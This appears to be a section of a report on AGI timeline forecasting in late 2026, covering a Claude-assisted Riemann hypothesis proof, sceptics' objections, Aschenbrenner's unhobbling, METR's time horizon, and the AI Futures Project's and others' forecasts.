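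In November 2026, LeCun held to his view after the most impressive result so far from a language model. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an unreleased version of Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how prime numbers are distributed. Two days later, Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. He did not name a model or offer specific evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). NDTV (2026) quotes LeCun's reply that there was still no "level-5" autonomous driving, meaning cars that drive themselves in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. He added that no robot came close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

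The proof has held up. It consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language for checking mathematics. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a joint statement of 21 November in which two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified the result. They had run several independent checkers, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false argument. Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also verified the proof on his own computer. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines.

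People still have to work out what the proof means. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) cites the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying that no human yet fully understands it. Alpöge also claims a more general version of the hypothesis, which the November certificate does not cover. In early December, The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize, because its rules were written before such AI existed.

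The Riemann proof is strong evidence against the idea that language models can only rearrange what people already know. When OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker result in October, mathematicians found that it used many familiar ideas. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that Jonathan Keating of Oxford had a different first impression of the Riemann proof. But Alpöge steered Claude towards a promising approach, and Lean could check each step automatically. Mathematics is therefore close to ideal for a model that needs many attempts, and success there is little evidence of whether the model could learn a job from a few months of ambiguous experience.

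LeCun's driving example is better evidence about AI as a whole than about language models, because self-driving cars do not generally rely on language models. As one user told LeCun, a 17-year-old has also had 17 years of training. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, which at 30 miles an hour is about 6.7 million hours. That is more than 300,000 times as long as a 20-hour driving course, but only about 67 times as long as a 17-year-old has been awake. People are still much more efficient learners, especially since Waymo also uses billions of simulated miles, but counting only their driving lessons greatly exaggerates the gap.

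### Earlier claims about what models could never do

François Chollet's objection has changed the most as models have improved. In 2024, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* summarised his view that language models can't solve truly novel problems and will never do the work of AI researchers, however large they become. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats his 2024 claim that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Reasoning models have since solved most of the puzzles in his first two tests, and Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's research work, though under human supervision. ARC Prize still defends efficient learning as the standard, and Astra has met it only in short games.

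Other predictions of this kind have failed. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* notes that, as recently as 2020, some people argued that no pure language model would ever correctly complete "Three plus five equals". The essay cited models' poor performance on puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks as evidence of a possible limit, especially when researchers disguised the puzzles with unfamiliar words. OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on both versions a few months later, and the essay's author became more confident that language models could reason generally.

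This record is a good reason to doubt that language models can never learn on the job, but a weaker reason to expect a modest solution. The models that overcame the earlier limits had usually received much more pretraining or a new kind of reinforcement learning, and a better prompt would not have been enough. Continual learning could likewise take developers several more years of expensive training to solve.

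### What would settle the question

A good test of this objection would be to give an agent with fixed weights an unfamiliar job for months and let it keep whatever notes and files it made. At the end, researchers would compare its work with that of a fresh copy of the same model, then compare the difference with how much human beginners improved over the same period. They would have to use one model throughout, because after an upgrade they couldn't separate the effects of experience from those of the developer's training.

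If the agent improved about as much as the people did, and kept those gains in a new session, the third premise would be false, because notes and a scaffold would have been enough. The objection would be much stronger if the notes stopped helping after a few weeks while people kept improving, and if tests with longer contexts and newer models repeatedly gave the same result.

Even if notes failed, small finetunes might succeed. To find out, researchers could update a model every night for a year and test whether it had learned the job without getting worse at anything else. O'Neill's experience suggests that current methods would fail well before the year was over. If a cheap method passed, learning on the job would be one more modest addition to a language model. If only a system with a different design passed, as LeCun, Sutton and Byrnes expect, AGI would require replacing the language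 model or making it a small part of another system.

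## How forecasters deal with the unknown difficulty

Nobody knows how much work separates current models from AGI, but forecasters must still put a date or a probability on it. Some count orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of improvement instead of years. One tally from 2022 used Minerva, Google's mathematics model, as the baseline for how much more powerful models would become in 25 years. Higher spending would contribute two to five orders of magnitude, better hardware two to four, and better algorithms four to eight. The stated total was 6 to 17, although the low estimates add up to eight.

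The tally came with a prediction that a model would score 80% to 90% on a set of competition mathematics problems within two years, up from Minerva's score of about 50%. By June 2024 the best models scored over 90%. The tally's assumed rate of one major algorithmic breakthrough every four to six years also now looks too slow. Chain-of-thought prompting, from 2022, counted as one such breakthrough, and large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning arrived less than three years later.

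The tally's main weakness is that it estimated how much improvement would come but not how much AGI would require. Its conclusion depended on a guess that a model a billion times as powerful as Minerva could match a human engineer.

### Aschenbrenner's "unhobbling"

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar count over a much shorter period in "From GPT-4 to AGI", the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. He expected a combined gain of three to six orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, with a best guess of five. This was about the same as the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and he found it "strikingly plausible" that another such jump would produce AGI. He defined AGI as an AI that could do all the work of an AI researcher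 or engineer, but he also wrote that it would automate basically all jobs people can do remotely, which is a higher bar.

Aschenbrenner separately counted "unhobbling", which meant removing obvious limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has. Before chain-of-thought prompting, for instance, people had models answer hard mathematics problems immediately, without working through the steps. Unhobbling resembles elicitation, but he also included longer contexts and reinforcement learning, which may add new abilities. He found these gains hard to express in orders of magnitude, so his count has no total for the kind of work that would turn a finished model into an agent.

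He did give a rough estimate for one of them. He thought models could make good use of only a few hundred tokens of reasoning, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought, while using millions would be like working for months. In experiments with the board game Hex, 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play had made up for about one order of magnitude less in training. If language models behaved similarly, four more orders of magnitude of computation spent on reasoning would have the same effect as about three more in training, roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough for models to make good use of that much reasoning.

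His list of limits makes it possible to check how far unhobbling has gone.

| Limit in June 2024 | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models mostly answer without thinking first | Reinforcement learning has removed this limit. It cost 3.8% as much as pretraining for R1-Zero, and a larger share in some later models. |
| They handle only short exchanges | Agents can work for hours, but people still intervene in many long tasks. |
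| They can't use a computer | They can, though the best models fail nearly half of the office tasks in AutomationBench. |
| They have no long-term memory | Scaffolds save notes and summaries, but the weights stay the same. |
| They know nothing about the user's company | They can read its files, but don't learn the job as an employee would. |

Aschenbrenner identified the right limits and was right that reinforcement learning could teach models to reason at length. The two least resolved limits both concern lasting learning, which he had hoped very long contexts might provide. The date he forecast for AGI is still a year away.

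### Two illustrations

Aschenbrenner used to think that, given the uncertainty about what AGI requires, forecasters should spread its probability over many decades. He later concluded that they should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude of effort instead of years, because developers were moving through those orders of magnitude quickly.

Suppose, for illustration, that the effort needed is equally likely to lie in any of six orders of magnitude, so each has a 1 in 6 chance. If developers try the two lowest without success, four equally likely possibilities remain, and the chance that the next order of magnitude is enough rises to 1 in 4.

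The date then depends on how fast developers can increase their effort. At Aschenbrenner's pace of five orders of magnitude in four years, the next order of magnitude takes less than ten months. He expected the pace to fall sharply after the early 2030s, because companies can't keep multiplying their spending. If one order of magnitude took a decade, the same 1-in-4 chance would be spread over ten years. He therefore thought AGI would probably arrive either within about a decade or much later.

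The illustration assumes that some amount of this effort will be enough. If there is instead a 20% chance that no amount will be, each order of magnitude starts with about a 13% chance of being enough. After two failures, the chance that the next order of magnitude is enough rises only to 18%, while the chance that no amount will be enough rises to 27%.

Another illustration, also with invented numbers, concerns several routes to the same goal. Suppose longer reinforcement learning, better scaffolds and AI-led research each have a 30% chance of producing AGI. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

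1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

Now suppose that all three also need a solution to one common obstacle, which has a 40% chance of being solvable in time, and that each route then works 75% of the time. Each route still has a 30% chance, since 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. But the chance that at least one succeeds falls to

0.4 × (1 − 0.25³) ≈ 39%.

The chance would be 97% with ten independent routes, but it could never exceed 40% with the common obstacle. The leading candidate for such an obstacle is learning on the job.

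Forecasters who disagree about whether the routes share an obstacle will also draw different conclusions when one route fails or succeeds. If the routes are independent, one failure leaves each of the others with a 30% chance of success. If they share an obstacle, a failure suggests that it is still there, and the chance for each of the others falls to about 11%. A success would show that the obstacle is gone and raise their chances to 75%.

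### METR's time horizon

To forecast when models will reach some level, researchers need a measure of how far they have come. METR's time horizon expresses this in human working time. METR gives models tasks and rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes people. It then fits a curve to find the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. A simple curve of this kind is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b),

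where t is the time a person needs, H is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and the horizon is eight hours, the model completes 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. The horizon is not how long the model can run, and it does not mean that the model can replace a person for a day.

The AI Futures Project, a group best known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses the horizon as an anchor, a measured trend that it extends to a future milestone. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding, despite its flaws. The trend had been fairly regular, and human working time is easier to relate to a job than a test score is.

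The milestone was an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had assumed that this would require an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he reduced the task length to one year. If the length of tasks that AI can complete at that success rate doubles every four months, this change alone brings the milestone about six months closer, because log₂(3) × 4 ≈ 6.3. This and other changes moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

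The horizon becomes harder to estimate as models come close to completing every task in the test. On the same curve with b at 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon would complete 89% of five-hour tasks, and one with an 80-hour horizon would complete 94%. On 20 such tasks, the difference is about one success, so one lucky success could double the estimated horizon. Longer tasks would distinguish the models better, but METR would have to pay experts for days or weeks of work to measure how long each one takes.

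METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and others that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

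Much long work cannot be checked automatically, and better coverage of long tasks does not solve this problem. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model could do a week of research in which it has to choose the question.

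### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

By August, the forecasters were less willing to rely on the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also added AI companies' revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers) as anchors.

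Their simplest uplift model assumes that uplift minus one, the extra speed due to AI, doubles at a constant rate. The time left is then

doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (current uplift − 1)).

The AI Futures Project gives Kokotajlo's median estimates as a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These put the milestone about 21 months away, around May 2028. But he also gave 1.04 as a rough lower bound on current uplift, based on a METR study. With that value, the same formula puts the milestone about 44 months away, in 2030. Uncertainty about how much AI helps programmers today can move the forecast by two years.

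All three anchors gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people guessed many of the inputs, and they say they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's forecast was overconfident. He lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to allow for problems nobody had thought of.

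The group also checks its scenario against events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

The largest change came after METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

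Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, they now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, there will be an AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

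The forecasters' calculations for the AI researcher give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. These calculations are not independent, because METR's report was the largest influence on the forecasters. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. The faster trend also depends partly on unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace.

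### Metaculus and a survey of researchers

Other forecasts give later dates, but for different milestones. On Metaculus, a website that combines users' predictions, the median in late July was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The earlier milestone involves a conversation test, school mathematics, language puzzles and an old video game. The later one adds harder tests and requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car. These forecasts were made before METR's November report.

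These forecasts don't directly address whether present methods are enough. A 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people on that question, most of them academics. About 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. This is good evidence that many researchers expected something to be missing, but it doesn't show how large they thought the missing part was. Someone who thought language models needed only a new form of memory that was easy to add could have given the same answer as someone who wanted to replace them entirely. The survey also came before most of the results from reasoning models.

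### Why the dates differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of AGI. Metaculus users expect the two milestones with "general AI" in their names to arrive about four years apart. The AI Futures Project's broader milestone covers all white-collar work, so its date depends on the kind of work that takes longest to automate. An AI that took over AI research in 2027 could still fail that test for years if it was poor at negotiation, for example. The distinction matters less to Aschenbrenner, who expects automated researchers to solve the remaining problems. Lifland and colleagues likewise see a substantial chance that the broader milestone will follow within months.

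The chance of a common missing piece explains another part. The AI Futures Project's model converts the difficulty of each milestone into an amount of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. This works if more of the same kinds of progress will eventually be enough. If an obstacle requires an idea nobody has had yet, the model can represent it only as a higher compute requirement or through the forecasters' own adjustments. In August, Lifland moved his forecast slightly later to account for unknown limitations and possible shortages of training data. Someone who thinks a missing piece is more likely should give a larger chance to AGI arriving much later, even after a year of rapid progress.

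Forecasters also disagree about how much AI will speed up AI research. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's current pace was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If AGI needed four more years of work at the historical rate, that work would take about three years at the lower figure and 16 months at the higher, even with no further acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

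Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. Naam argues that the tasks models can complete in real work are much shorter than METR's trend suggests, because tests tend to use tidy problems with clear answers. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal task horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend had predicted. Some of the gap may be a difference between companies, because METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, while Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail. Real-world success rates can also understate progress if researchers give agents messier tasks as the agents improve.

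Mowshowitz takes a position between the two. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. If nobody slows development down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if there was still nothing close to one by the end of 2028.
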